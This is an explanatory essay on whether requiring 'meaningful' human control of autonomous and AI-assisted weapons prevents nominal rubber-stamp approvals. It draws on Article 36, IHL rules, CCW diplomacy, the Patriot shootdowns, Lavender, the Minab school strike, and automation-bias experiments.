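# Does "meaningful" stop human control of weapons from being a rubber stamp?

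## Human approval of weapon use and the origin of "meaningful human control"

Meaningful human control of weapons is a proposed requirement that people keep a substantive role, not just a formal one, in decisions to use force. A British campaign group introduced the phrase in 2013, when governments were starting to discuss weapons that could pick their own targets. Diplomats, lawyers and military analysts now use it widely but disagree about what it requires. The phrase includes "meaningful" because "human control" alone requires very little. A military can have a person approve every strike at the end of an automated process and truthfully report that a human authorized each one. If the approvals do not depend on any judgement about the target, they are rubber stamps. The dispute is over whether a word such as "meaningful" rules out such approvals.

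### Autonomous weapons and the loop

After an expert meeting in March 2014, the International Committee of the Red Cross, or ICRC (2014), reported that there was no internationally agreed definition of an autonomous weapon. In practice, most writers define one by who picks the target. The philosopher of technology Peter Asaro (2012), in *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, includes any system that can select a target and start a potentially lethal attack without direct human supervision or involvement in that decision. The defense analyst Paul Scharre, in *Autonomy, “Killer Robots,” and Human Control in the Use of Force*, applies much the same test and adds that the machine's sophistication doesn't matter. His main example is the Israeli Harpy, a fairly simple aircraft that circles over a wide area, looks for enemy radars and destroys the ones it finds, without anyone choosing the particular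 radar. A cruise missile falls outside the definition because a person chose its target before launch, even though it may fly for hours without any contact with its operators. A remotely piloted drone also falls outside it if its crew decides when to fire.

Target-recommendation software sorts sensor data or intelligence reports and proposes targets to a person, who decides whether to attack. Because a person authorizes each attack, a weapon aimed this way is not autonomous under either definition. But if the person accepts whatever the software proposes, the software has in effect picked the targets, and the only difference from an autonomous weapon is that someone clicks to approve each attack. Project Ploughshares' *Meaningful human control and AI-enabled warfare* accordingly treats recommendation software and autonomous weapons as one problem.

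Military writers describe the human role by its place in "the loop", a term from human factors engineering, the study of how people and machines work together. For weapons, the loop is the cycle of decisions that leads to an attack. The US Air Force, as Asaro explains, divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. With a human *in* the loop, a person must approve each engagement. With a human *on* the loop, the machine selects and engages targets while a person watches and can veto. With a human *off* the loop (many writers say "out of"), no person is involved once the weapon is active.

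On-the-loop weapons are old and common. In *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (2015), Michael Horowitz and Scharre counted at least 30 countries with defensive systems that shoot down incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft when a human might be too slow to respond. People set the rules for these systems, switch them on, supervise them and can switch them off, but they do not trigger each shot.

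These labels describe a person's position in the decision process, but not what the person knows, how long they have to think, or whether they ever refuse. Before the phrase "meaningful human control" existed, Asaro wrote that putting a human into the decision is necessary but not sufficient.

### What the law asks of the person who decides

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, applies to attacks with any weapon, and three of its rules matter most here. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and to direct attacks only at military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects is excessive relative to the military advantage. *Precautions in attack* require those who plan or decide on an attack to verify the target, to choose means and methods that keep civilian harm low, and to cancel or suspend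 the attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

An example from the campaign group Article 36 involves the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions. A sensor-fused weapon comes down over an area that a commander has chosen, searches for something like the heat of an armored vehicle's engine, and strikes the first object that matches. The group's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) points out that a tractor, a lorry or a school bus might match too. Distinction requires the commander to have good grounds for thinking the engines in that area belong to military vehicles. If a bus may be on the same road as the tanks, proportionality requires the commander to weigh the possible deaths against the value of destroying the tanks. Taking precautions would mean checking the road first, shrinking the search area, or waiting.

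Applying the rules of international humanitarian law (IHL) takes judgement. The proportionality rule, for example, has no stated threshold, so someone has to make a moral judgement about the particular case, and that person needs to know something about the target, the weapon and the surroundings. The duties under IHL also fall on people, because a machine cannot owe a legal duty. An approver who knows nothing about the target therefore cannot apply the rules, even if a form records their approval.

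### How Article 36 came to the phrase

The group shares its name with the article of the 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions that obliges states to check whether new weapons are lawful. It started from a promise by Lord Astor of Hever, a British defense minister, who told the House of Lords on 26 March 2013 that "the operation of weapons systems will always be under human control". Two years earlier, however, the Ministry of Defence had published a doctrine note describing an unmanned aircraft that looks for a type of target and reports what it finds to a human supervisor, who may then authorize an attack. According to the note, letting the aircraft fire based on its own sensors would be "only a small technical step" from there, and "entirely legal" so long as the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL.

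In *Killer Robots* (2013), Article 36 compared the minister's promise with the doctrine and asked what "human control" could mean if both were British policy. It observed that nobody envisages a weapon for which humans set no parameters at all. The minister's promise, read literally, might therefore exclude nothing. The group asked the government to commit instead to "meaningful human control over individual attacks", by which it meant at least an informed operator, a positive act to start the attack, and accountability for the result. Ministers had been saying that existing law was enough to regulate such weapons. Article 36 replied that existing law does not explicitly require this kind of human control over each attack, and that a treaty should. The paper came out on 23 April 2013, the day the group hosted the London launch of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (Article 36, *Campaigners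 say UK rejection of killer robots is not yet watertight*, 2013).

The words "over individual attacks" were an important part of the proposal because legality under IHL is judged attack by attack. Article 36 feared that, as weapons ran for longer over wider areas, militaries would stretch the idea of "an attack" until one approval covered what used to be many separate decisions. Approving a hundred strikes at once has much the same result as rubber-stamping each one. Most people who took up the phrase left out "over individual attacks". The UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, observed in 2014 that this had left it unclear what humans were supposed to control: the weapon, its critical functions, or each attack.

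### The button and the light

The standard illustration of nominal approval is a person who presses a button whenever a light goes on. This image, which does not appear in the April 2013 paper, derives from a passage in Asaro's 2012 article. Asaro imagined a poorly trained person whose job is to verify a list of designated targets streaming on a screen and press a button to authorize the attack. He wrote that such a person "may be no better than an automaton" when short of time or information, or under extreme stress.

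Article 36 used a simpler version of the scene in its memorandum of November 2013, in which the person "simply pressed a 'fire button' every time a light came on" and had no other information. The group repeated the example in a briefing for diplomats the next spring (Article 36, 2014) and added that control must be "meaningful not formulaic". Horowitz and Scharre put the person in a room with a light bulb and credited both sources.

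In the pared-down version, the weapon fires when, and only when, the light is on. A wire from the light to the trigger would send the same shots to the same targets, so the person contributes no judgment. Yet in the usual vocabulary this counts as a human in the loop, the most demanding of the three arrangements, because no shot can happen without a human act. A person can rely on machines and still have control. Horowitz and Scharre compare this case with a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too far away to see, knowing about it only from sensors and computers. They count that as control because the pilot combines the sensor data with other knowledge of the weapon and the situation and judges whether this shot is lawful.

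Asaro's version is the harder case, and closer to software that recommends targets. His operator has a screen, some information and the power to refuse. Whether the operator's approvals involve any judgement depends on training, time and stress, which all come in degrees, and an outsider could not tell from a log of button presses. The light bulb example shows that nominal approval is possible, but it gives little help in deciding when a real operator's approval has become nominal.

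Richard Moyes, the group's managing partner, later reduced the reasoning to two premises in Article 36 (2016). The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second is that a human who presses "fire" in response to a computer's indications, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not exercise control in any substantive sense. It follows that some human control is necessary and that it must be substantial, and "meaningful" is the term for that threshold. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a companion briefing by Roff and Moyes, starts from the same two premises.

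Moyes acknowledged that the word "meaningful" does not specify how much human control is enough. He wrote that "appropriate", "effective", "sufficient" or "necessary" would each have left the same question open, and that the main purpose of "meaningful" was to signal that somebody still had to define the control required. So the people who coined the phrase offered the qualifier as a placeholder for states to define through negotiation.

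### Three worries, and who takes the blame

Horowitz and Scharre went through what advocates of the phrase had written and found three worries behind it.

*Accountability* comes first. A weapon that complies with the law when it works properly might still malfunction and hit the wrong target. No human chose that target, so perhaps no human is accountable for the strike. Their example is the American Patriot air defense system, which shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq in 2003 and killed the crews.

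The second is *moral responsibility*. Machines are not moral agents, and weighing civilian deaths against a military gain is a moral judgement. Some advocates hold that a human should make that judgement even if a machine could stay within the law.

*Controllability* concerns the scale of possible errors. A soldier who misjudges a situation may fire on the wrong person, whereas a faulty autonomous weapon could go on to attack many wrong targets. Militaries do not want weapons they cannot control, but they might accept the risk for fear of falling behind a rival.

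The person at the light bulb makes no moral judgement and cannot notice a malfunction, because the light looks the same whether the target is a tank or a bus. Nominal approval does seem to help with accountability, since it puts a name on the record, but it can do harm by directing blame at the wrong person. Madeleine Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, describes how blame for the failure of an automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, who had little control over it, much as the crumple zone of a car takes the force of a crash. This can happen to a nominal approver because the record shows who authorized the strike, which draws attention away from the people who designed the software, set the pace of work and decided what the approver would see. One of Elish's cases is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, which early news reports blamed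 mainly on human error, although the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a critical tank.

### Where states discuss it

The main forum is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 UN treaty under which states prohibit or restrict particular weapons through separate protocols. Its fourth protocol gave campaigners a precedent by banning blinding laser weapons before anyone had used them on a battlefield. At the first CCW meeting on autonomous weapons, a speaker urged delegates to ban these weapons pre-emptively too (UN Geneva, *Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons*, 2014). The CCW also appealed to campaigners because all five permanent members of the UN Security Council belong to it (Human Rights Watch, 2014). The member states agreed in November 2013 to discuss autonomous weapons, and 87 countries sent representatives to the first meeting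 in May 2014. A 2016 review conference then created the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which has discussed the regulation of these weapons since 2017. UNA-UK's *UK leadership required to control "killer robots"* describes the lobbying for the group.

The CCW decides by consensus. A proposal passes only if no member state objects, so each of the 128 parties has something close to a veto. At their conference in November 2026, the parties could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). Russia blocked formal negotiations, and the talks will continue until 2028 (Stanciuc, 2026, *You cannot hold a machine accountable*). CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from large arms producers, including the United States. Under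 the consensus rule, any phrase about human control has to be acceptable both to states that want a strict limit and to states that want hardly any, and using an undefined adjective such as "meaningful" is one of the easier ways to satisfy both.

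## The objection set out premise by premise

An adjective loose enough to win consensus in Geneva may also be loose enough for any state to satisfy without changing how it approves strikes. That is the main objection to putting "meaningful" in front of "human control". It has four premises:

1. A person can satisfy a rule that requires human approval by clicking "approve", without making any judgement about the target.
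2. Adding an adjective to the rule changes what it requires only if there is a test for when the adjective applies.
3. The tests on offer rely on further evaluative words, such as "informed", "sufficient" and "proper".
4. The state whose conduct is in question usually applies the test itself, and the evidence of whether an approval involved judgement is in the operator's head.

If all four premises are true, a military can go on approving strikes as before and describe the approvals as meaningful. Critics who used to ask whether a human approved must now ask whether the approval was meaningful, and they have no better way to find out. The conclusion is only that practice *need not* change. A government that takes the word seriously might give its officers more time or better information, but adopting the word would not require it to.

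The problem comes from combining evaluative wording with self-assessment. A court applying the test could settle the meaning of "sufficient information" case by case. A state that assesses itself can decide what counts as "sufficient" and so pass without lying, whereas under an exact test a state that fell short would have to lie to pass.

### Who raised it

Horowitz and Scharre warned in 2015 that without a clear definition, the phrase "meaningful human control" risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase", and that at best it "merely shifts the debate to, 'what is meaningful?'" They also worried that people would think the phrase had resolved the issues when it had become an "empty platitude". They gave these as reasons to define the phrase, and their own definition relied on informed decisions, sufficient information and proper training.

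In *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof (2016) predicted that states would stop arguing about "meaningful" and "control" and start arguing about what counts as "informed decisions", "sufficient information" or "proper training". She thought this would be a more productive argument, but that the imprecision would remain. She imagined three states that all endorse meaningful human control. State X takes it to mean a human in the loop, State Y a human on the loop, and State Z only that people wrote the program. Crootof cites an observer's report that an American delegate implied much the same as State Z at the 2014 meeting in Geneva, on the grounds that humans are responsible for the programming.

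Neither work goes as far as the four premises. Horowitz and Scharre wanted a better definition, and Crootof thought some imprecision was useful in international law. But the complaint about vagueness has lasted. A 2026 essay in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls "meaningful" the Achilles' heel of the debate, and Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* asks what the threshold for "meaningful" is.

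### Vagueness, regress and gaming

People who call the word "meaningful" empty often confuse three faults, each of which can occur without the others. A word is *vague* if there are borderline cases in which well-informed people cannot say whether it applies. A definition leads to a *regress* if it explains the word using others that need explaining in the same way. A rule is open to *gaming* if people can meet its wording without achieving its purpose (formal satisfaction).

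Suppose a rule says that an officer must spend at least 20 seconds on each target. The rule is precise, and there is no regress because a clock can show whether the officer followed it. But it is very easy to game, since the software could keep the "approve" button greyed out for 20 seconds while the officer looks away. Civil aviation has a rather similar rule. Under the certification standards that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly as long as the pilot gets a specified amount of time to take over in an emergency. Human factors researchers have found that people are bad at taking over at the last minute. But the certificate covers only the software, so if the handover goes wrong, officially only the pilot can have failed.

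Suppose a rule allows an officer to approve only strikes that a reasonable commander would approve on the same information. "Reasonable" is about as vague as "meaningful", and lawyers could argue over the borderline cases for years, but people other than the officer can apply it. A court can read the file, hear from experienced commanders and conclude that none of them would have approved this strike. The officer cannot change that conclusion by declaring the approval reasonable.

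A regress does little harm if it soon ends in something people can check. For example, "informed" could mean that the officer has seen images of the building from the past hour and knows who lives there. Horowitz and Scharre's account takes longer to reach something checkable. They define "adequate" information as enough for an "informed decision" about whether the attack is lawful. Lawfulness then depends on IHL, but the proportionality rule relies on another evaluative word, "excessive".

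The faults also need different fixes. Replacing a vague word with a number removes the vagueness, but often makes gaming easier, because people then know exactly how little they have to do. A number can also hide a judgement. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) turns meaningful human control into a weighted score for how well the deploying state understands the system and can predict it, override it, intervene in time, and audit its decisions afterwards. The paper found no published study that could supply the relative weights. The score is precise, but somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice may decide which systems pass.

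### Four test cases

Four imaginary people each approve a strike, and each time the log records that a human approved it. Their cases show the distinctions that the word "meaningful" is needed to mark.

The *button-and-light operator* from Article 36's briefings gives nominal approval by construction.

*An officer with a full file and 20 seconds* is harder to classify. The file contains everything a careful person would want to know, but the officer has time to read perhaps a paragraph. A short time does not rule out control by itself. Horowitz and Scharre count it as control when a fighter pilot has only seconds to decide whether to fire, or when soldiers entering a room have only fractions of a second. But the pilot already has the background knowledge and needs those seconds for one narrow question, while the officer still has to get that knowledge from the file. If the officer had studied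 it the day before, 20 seconds might be enough to check that nothing had changed. Reasonable people could disagree about how much the officer must already know.

Suppose an officer has an hour to decide but no real power to refuse. She reads everything and concludes that the building is probably a school. She signs anyway, because she knows that if she refuses, her superior will replace her with someone who will sign. Her approval is nominal because it does not depend on her judgement. A checklist of information, time and training would not reveal this problem. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) notes that how much discretion a person can exercise depends partly on the structure of the organization and on relative power.

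*An attentive officer who sees only the machine's summary* has time and can refuse, but other people have decided what she will see. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022), in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?*, describes how this can happen with good intentions. In her example, people testing a targeting system keep distrusting it when a real target is next to something that looks like a school bus but isn't. The developers remove the misleading detail from the display, and the testers then correctly accept the system's recommendations. Accuracy has improved, but the developers have also adjusted the display until people agree with the machine. If the object is one day a real school bus, even a very attentive officer may have no way of knowing.

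An exact definition might not distinguish these four people. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025) use computability theory, the mathematics of what machines can calculate, to classify arrangements by whether a human's answers can change the machine's output. They call an arrangement "trivial monitoring" if the human can only let the process finish or stop it, because the machine computes the same result whoever is watching. All four people formally fall into this class because each can only accept or refuse what the machine proposes, but so would an expert who studied every file and refused half of them. Chiodo and colleagues accept that stopping a machine can be a crucial safety role, and they treat the ways it can fail separately. These include too little reaction time, too little power and incomplete outputs, which are the problems facing the three officers.

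### How well the premises hold up

Few people dispute that an operator can click to approve an attack without exercising real control. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of public attitudes to military AI in nine countries, treats it as a known risk that time pressure and complexity make oversight "more formal than meaningful". The best reply is that critics who worry about the click are focusing on the wrong stage. In CERL's *Magnifying human confusion*, written just after a 2024 conference in Vienna, Heather Roff argues that meaningful human control was always about the processes and rules that people set up before, during and after a war, and never required someone to push a button for every engagement. If she is right, an empty click at the end may not matter much, provided that people set strict limits earlier. But the click is still empty. Her argument also lets governments cite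 more things as evidence of control, since every military has rules and procedures, and somebody then has to ask whether those amount to control.

The word "meaningful" might have an effect even without a test, by changing what a government has to explain. If a rule requires only human approval, a government can satisfy it by producing the log, but if the approval must be *meaningful*, the government also has to say what the officer knew and could have done. That fits the purpose Article 36 gave the word, as a placeholder for states to fill in. The group says that critics who fixate on its vagueness "miss the point".

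However, a burden of proof needs someone, such as a court, who can demand an answer and draw a conclusion if none comes. A diplomatic meeting that works by consensus has no such power, and a government risks embarrassment at most there. According to Roff, Moyes said privately that the phrase was a "political concept" for getting states to negotiate. States did take it up, but after ten years of debate Roff, who had worked on the idea with Moyes, saw little clarity and wrote that the requirements for "meaningful" control had become a set of "sliding goal posts".

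The complaint about evaluative words goes too far if it means that such words exclude nothing. The button-and-light operator is not informed on any reading of "informed". Crootof says that, at the extremes, this operator clearly lacks meaningful control and a well-trained, informed person who monitors and approves every action clearly has it. If a government claimed that the operator had meaningful control, everyone would know the claim was false. The proportionality rule is no more exact, but it still plainly forbids destroying a full apartment block to kill one sentry.

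In practice, an operator would have more than a light bulb to go on, and with a screen, a short file and a training course, it is harder to judge whether the control is meaningful. The Lieber Institute's *How Meaningful is "Meaningful Human Control" in LAWS Regulation?* points out that "sufficient training" describes the operator's competence and does not imply any particular degree or quality of control. Article 36 admits that its own proposed elements of control all contain tests of "sufficiency". In its example, a commander attacks a group of armored vehicles. If the vehicles are in a small area that the commander knows about, one decision might reasonably cover them all. As the area grows, the commander knows less about it, and neither existing law nor Article 36's list defines how much knowledge is enough. Words like "informed" and "sufficient" therefore rule out the worst arrangements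 but leave most realistic ones open to argument.

The claim that the evidence is in the operator's head is the weakest part of the objection. Most differences between the four test cases are a matter of record. An investigator could find out how long the file was open, what was on the screen, how often officers refused and what happened to those who did. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) treats meaningful human control as a property of a whole system of people and machines, from its design through to later review. On that approach, an investigator would rely mainly on documents and tests. Investigators could also ask officers for their reasons, although Crootof and colleagues note a lively debate about how far people make up such reasons afterwards. The difficult case is an officer who has time, authority and a good display but doesn't look. Investigators would learn very little about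 that officer from one approval, but a good deal from several hundred that included some obviously bad targets.

Self-assessment is harder to answer. The military under suspicion holds the records that would settle the question and may well classify them. Outsiders who get access can judge afterwards, but they are most likely to try when a strike has visibly gone wrong. Few people will investigate a rubber-stamped strike that hit the right target. In a briefing on the reviews that states carry out on their own new weapons, Article 36 (2016) raised a similar worry. It argued that the decision must not rest solely with the states thinking of acquiring autonomous weapons, because they might read the rules narrowly and reach inconsistent results. The group proposed agreeing international rules. But if those rules require "meaningful" control and each state still decides whether it has complied,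 the same problem remains.

### Whether the word makes things worse

The stronger objection is that the word "meaningful" does harm, rather than merely changing nothing, because it lets people certify that a powerless operator was in control.

Suppose the officer with 20 seconds approves a strike that kills a family. Under a rule that requires only human approval, the officer can say that the system allowed no time to think, and nobody has officially claimed otherwise. If the military has certified the arrangement as meaningful human control, that defense contradicts an official finding, and the people who set the 20-second limit can point to the certificate.

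Crootof calls the person at the button "likely a legal and moral scapegoat", and one of Elish's cases shows how quickly people can blame the nearest human. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona while a safety driver was at the wheel. Soon afterwards the local police chief said Uber was probably not at fault, and did not rule out charges against the driver. Two months later, federal investigators reported that the car's software had misidentified the pedestrian, and that an automatic braking feature that might have stopped the car had been switched off while the car was driving itself.

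Campaigners see the phrase as a safeguard against this kind of confusion over responsibility. Stop Killer Robots (2026) told the GGE in March that accountability is possible only if there is meaningful human control. Even if that is true, a government's claim that control was meaningful does not make the operator accountable, and the officer would be wrongly blamed if people assumed it did. Crootof doubts that even real control would settle who is legally responsible. A well-informed operator might deploy a well-tested weapon that then does something unpredictable and unlawful. Under international criminal law nobody would be liable, because nobody acted willfully. The officer may therefore have less to fear from a war crimes trial than from an internal inquiry or the press. Elish's article likewise concerns public perceptions of blame more than legal liability.

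The word "meaningful" may also reassure people who ought to stay worried. *The False Comfort of Human Oversight as an Antidote to A.I. Harm* (Berkman Klein Center, 2021) quotes Ben Green warning policymakers against presenting even "meaningful" human involvement as an antidote to the harms of algorithms. Davidovic fears that militaries will end up with "pretend human control", which looks safe and distracts from better solutions. She suggests that for some weapons, the better solution may be not to use AI at all.

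The word "meaningful" itself may not cause much of the harm. Nobody had certified the Uber driver's control as meaningful, so the case supports the charge only by analogy, and it shows that people can make scapegoats without the word. Elish also describes a case in which the operators escaped blame. In the mid-1980s, a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses. The technicians had no way of knowing, and the press and the plaintiffs blamed the machine and its manufacturer. By the time the accidents became public, investigators had spent months looking into the causes. How early a proper investigation starts may matter more than what anyone called the human's role beforehand.

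The word "meaningful" might even help the officer. Someone who clicked "approve" cannot deny that a human approved the strike, but can argue that the 20 seconds did not allow meaningful control. That argument can succeed only if it is heard by someone who did not design the system. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* mentions scholars who consider meaningful human control incomplete without some way to contest decisions. The officer who had an hour but no power to refuse would need such a hearing most, because her log shows an hour of study followed by a signature.

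## Evidence that human approval can become a formality

The rubber-stamp objection depends partly on whether people whose job is to approve a machine's proposals tend to approve them by default. If they rarely did, a rule requiring human approval would mostly work without the word "meaningful". The evidence comes from a few military cases and a larger number of experiments. The military cases involve real weapons, but outsiders seldom learn what the approver saw or thought. Experimenters control what participants see and can deliberately give them wrong advice, but participants' mistakes don't kill anyone.

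Accepting bad recommendations about as readily as good ones would be better evidence that a person's approval is a formality than a fast approval or a wrong strike. Neither of those proves it. A careful officer with bad intelligence will sometimes attack the wrong building, and someone who approves everything will still be right whenever the software is right.

People can go badly wrong using their own judgement, and the crew of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* would have done better to trust their ship's combat system. In July 1988 the ship shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people aboard. According to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel. The combat system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might.

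### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Patriot's radar tracks aircraft and missiles, its software classifies them, and the system then recommends a launch or launches by itself, depending on the mode. Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft over Iraq, a British Tornado and a US Navy F-18. The think tank CNAS (2017), which published the main study of these incidents, attributes them to a "complex mix of human and machine failures".

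The Tornado case reveals more about human approval, because the British Ministry of Defence published the findings of its board of inquiry in 2004. Patriot had classified the returning aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The crew believed they were under attack and had about a minute to decide. The signal that should have identified the Tornado as friendly was probably not working. The board found that the crew were fully trained, but that their training had focused on recognising generic threats rather than false alarms. They may well have thought hard during that minute, but they had little information except the classification they were supposed to be checking.

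The F-18 shootdown is a weaker example. According to Scharre's *Army of None* (2018), the battery was in automatic mode and fired once its crew had readied the launchers. If so, nobody approved the shot, and the crew lost track of what the system would do rather than rubber-stamping its advice.

In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) argues that the crews trusted the system so much because automation had turned operators into supervisors without the Army preparing them for the change. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory with more than 35 years' experience of Patriot and similar systems, says that crews practised routine drills and absorbed a culture of trusting the system without question. In 2005, a task force of the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, similarly called Patriot's operating protocol largely automatic and said that operators had learned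 to trust the software.

That trust was especially dangerous in 2003 because friendly aircraft outnumbered enemy missiles by about 4,000 to one, according to the task force. At that ratio, even if the software mistook only one friendly aircraft in 4,000 for a missile, a crew that fired on every alarm would fire on its own side half the time.

*Machine Failing* (2024) puts more of the blame on how militaries buy and develop software. It applies this explanation to the Patriot shootdowns, the *Vincennes* and the 2017 collision between the destroyer USS *John McCain* and an oil tanker, which killed ten sailors. The Navy first blamed the destroyer's crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with its navigation software. This explanation is compatible with Hawley's, since a badly designed display can leave an operator with little choice but to trust it. Neither account can supply a rate,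 because two shootdowns do not show how often Patriot crews looked at a false alarm and held their fire.

### Lavender and the 20-second check

The best-known report of rubber-stamping in war is *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), published by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which are run by Israeli and Palestinian journalists. It describes an AI system that the Israeli army used to mark tens of thousands of people in Gaza as suspected militants. Early in the war, the army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt the system's lists. It did not require them to examine the raw intelligence or find out why the software had picked someone. One source reported spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorizing a bombing, just to check that the target was male, and said they had "zero added-value as a human".

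According to the report, intelligence staff had checked a random sample of several hundred of the system's choices by hand and found that about 90 percent were affiliated with Hamas. The other 10 percent, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024) recounts, included people who had the same name as a Hamas member or had inherited a member's phone number. After this check, the army approved wider use of the lists.

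What the officers checked matters more than how long they took. Checking a target's sex can reveal that the software has marked a woman by mistake, but not that it has confused a man with a militant who shares his name. Suppose the software marks 1,000 men and 100 of them are the wrong people. An officer who checks only that each one is male will approve all 1,000 and be right 90 percent of the time, the same as the software alone.

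The Israeli military disputes this account. It says the system's output is only advisory and that humans still make the key decisions. In its reply, published in 2024, it also said that analysts must independently examine whether each target meets the legal definitions. Both sides agree that a human approved each target, but they disagree about what that person did before approving it.

Abraham's article has limits as evidence. According to The Conversation's *Israel accused of using AI to target thousands in Gaza*, it rests on interviews with six unnamed intelligence sources, and a parallel report in the Guardian used the same six. The Guardian report therefore adds little independent support. The 20-second figure is one person's estimate of their own routine during one stage of the war, and other officers may have taken longer. Still, the sources were describing their own work, and the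 approval they described was nominal in almost every respect.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war on Iran, an American strike hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian city of Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, while other reports put the number of children at 123. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of Maven, a system from the software company Palantir. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other data into one picture of the battlefield. It also helps plan strikes, including by suggesting which unit should carry them out (Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*).

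A thousand targets in a day averages one every 86 seconds. Many people work in parallel and planners can prepare targets in advance, so this isn't the time spent on each target, but it suggests there was little time for second thoughts. Steven Feldstein, a former US official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the time operators have to check targets "exceedingly small".

Bloomberg published the most detailed account of the Pentagon's internal review in September. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a strongly partisan newsletter, retells it at length. US databases still listed the site as military, although satellite images had shown a separate school there since about 2017. An analyst noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The Pentagon had also cut its civilian-protection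 staff by about 90 percent. Central Command, which ran the war, had one of its ten civilian-protection specialists left, and no civilian-harm official reviewed the site before the strike. With Maven's help, staff finished work on target lists in minutes that used to take hours. Some reportedly expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not.

IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) and Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026) give much the same causes. Earlier reporting put less blame on the software. In March, sources told Semafor that people, not AI, were to blame (*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*). The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* cites a Los Angeles Times report that traced the failure to the analyst's missed note and to systems that did not exchange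 information.

Palantir told Bloomberg that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies" and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. It has since added functions to Maven that recheck the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed.

None of these accounts describes the approval itself. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)), but that person's identity and what they saw are not public. AP (2026) noted in July that the Pentagon had not formally released any findings after more than 120 days, and according to O'Connor, it still had not done so on 26 November. The Pentagon says the strike remains under investigation.

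So Minab may not be a case of rubber-stamping. "Overreliance on AI" could mean that an officer accepted whatever Maven proposed, or that an attentive officer read a file describing a military compound and assumed that someone, or some program, had checked that it was current. The second officer would resemble the one in the earlier test cases who sees only the machine's summary. Reportedly, Central Command staff expected Maven to catch old intelligence, and Palantir says that was never its job. Each side could then take the other's silence as a sign that the target was valid.

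Crootof, writing for Lawfare in April, argues that the fault lies in a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, so whether AI was involved is the wrong question. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that in his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up that kind of error.

Outsiders may not be able to count the strikes that used AI. When journalists asked about particular airstrikes, a US military spokesperson told them there was "no way of knowing" whether AI had been used (Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026)). The role of AI in older strikes is only now becoming public. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in Syria during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr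 al-Baghdadi. Maven detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack that killed two men. A survivor said they were farm laborers on their way home, a claim the military rejected. The commander acted on Maven's detection, but nobody outside the military knows what else the commander considered.

### Experiments with wrong advice

*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation without enough checking. In the largest test of it in a military setting, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn asked about 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile. Participants gave an answer, received advice that supposedly came from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.

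People's reliance on the AI depended on how much they knew about the technology. Those who knew least were slightly averse to its advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and the effect leveled off among those who knew the most. Reliance also varied with the difficulty of the task and how competent the adviser was said to be. This is a problem for any military that expects a short introductory course to make its operators skeptical enough. But the participants were members of the public answering a survey, and the experiment measured how often they switched their answers. Switching is sensible if the advice is good.

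Colin Holbrook and colleagues removed that ambiguity in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). Participants in a simulated drone mission saw images briefly, judged whether each showed enemies or civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion before deciding whether to fire. The robot's opinions were random, so following them gave no advantage. When the robot disagreed, people reversed their judgement in most cases. Their accuracy fell from about 70 percent to about 50. However, they could not look at the image again, so they had only a fading memory of it to weigh against the robot's confident opinion.

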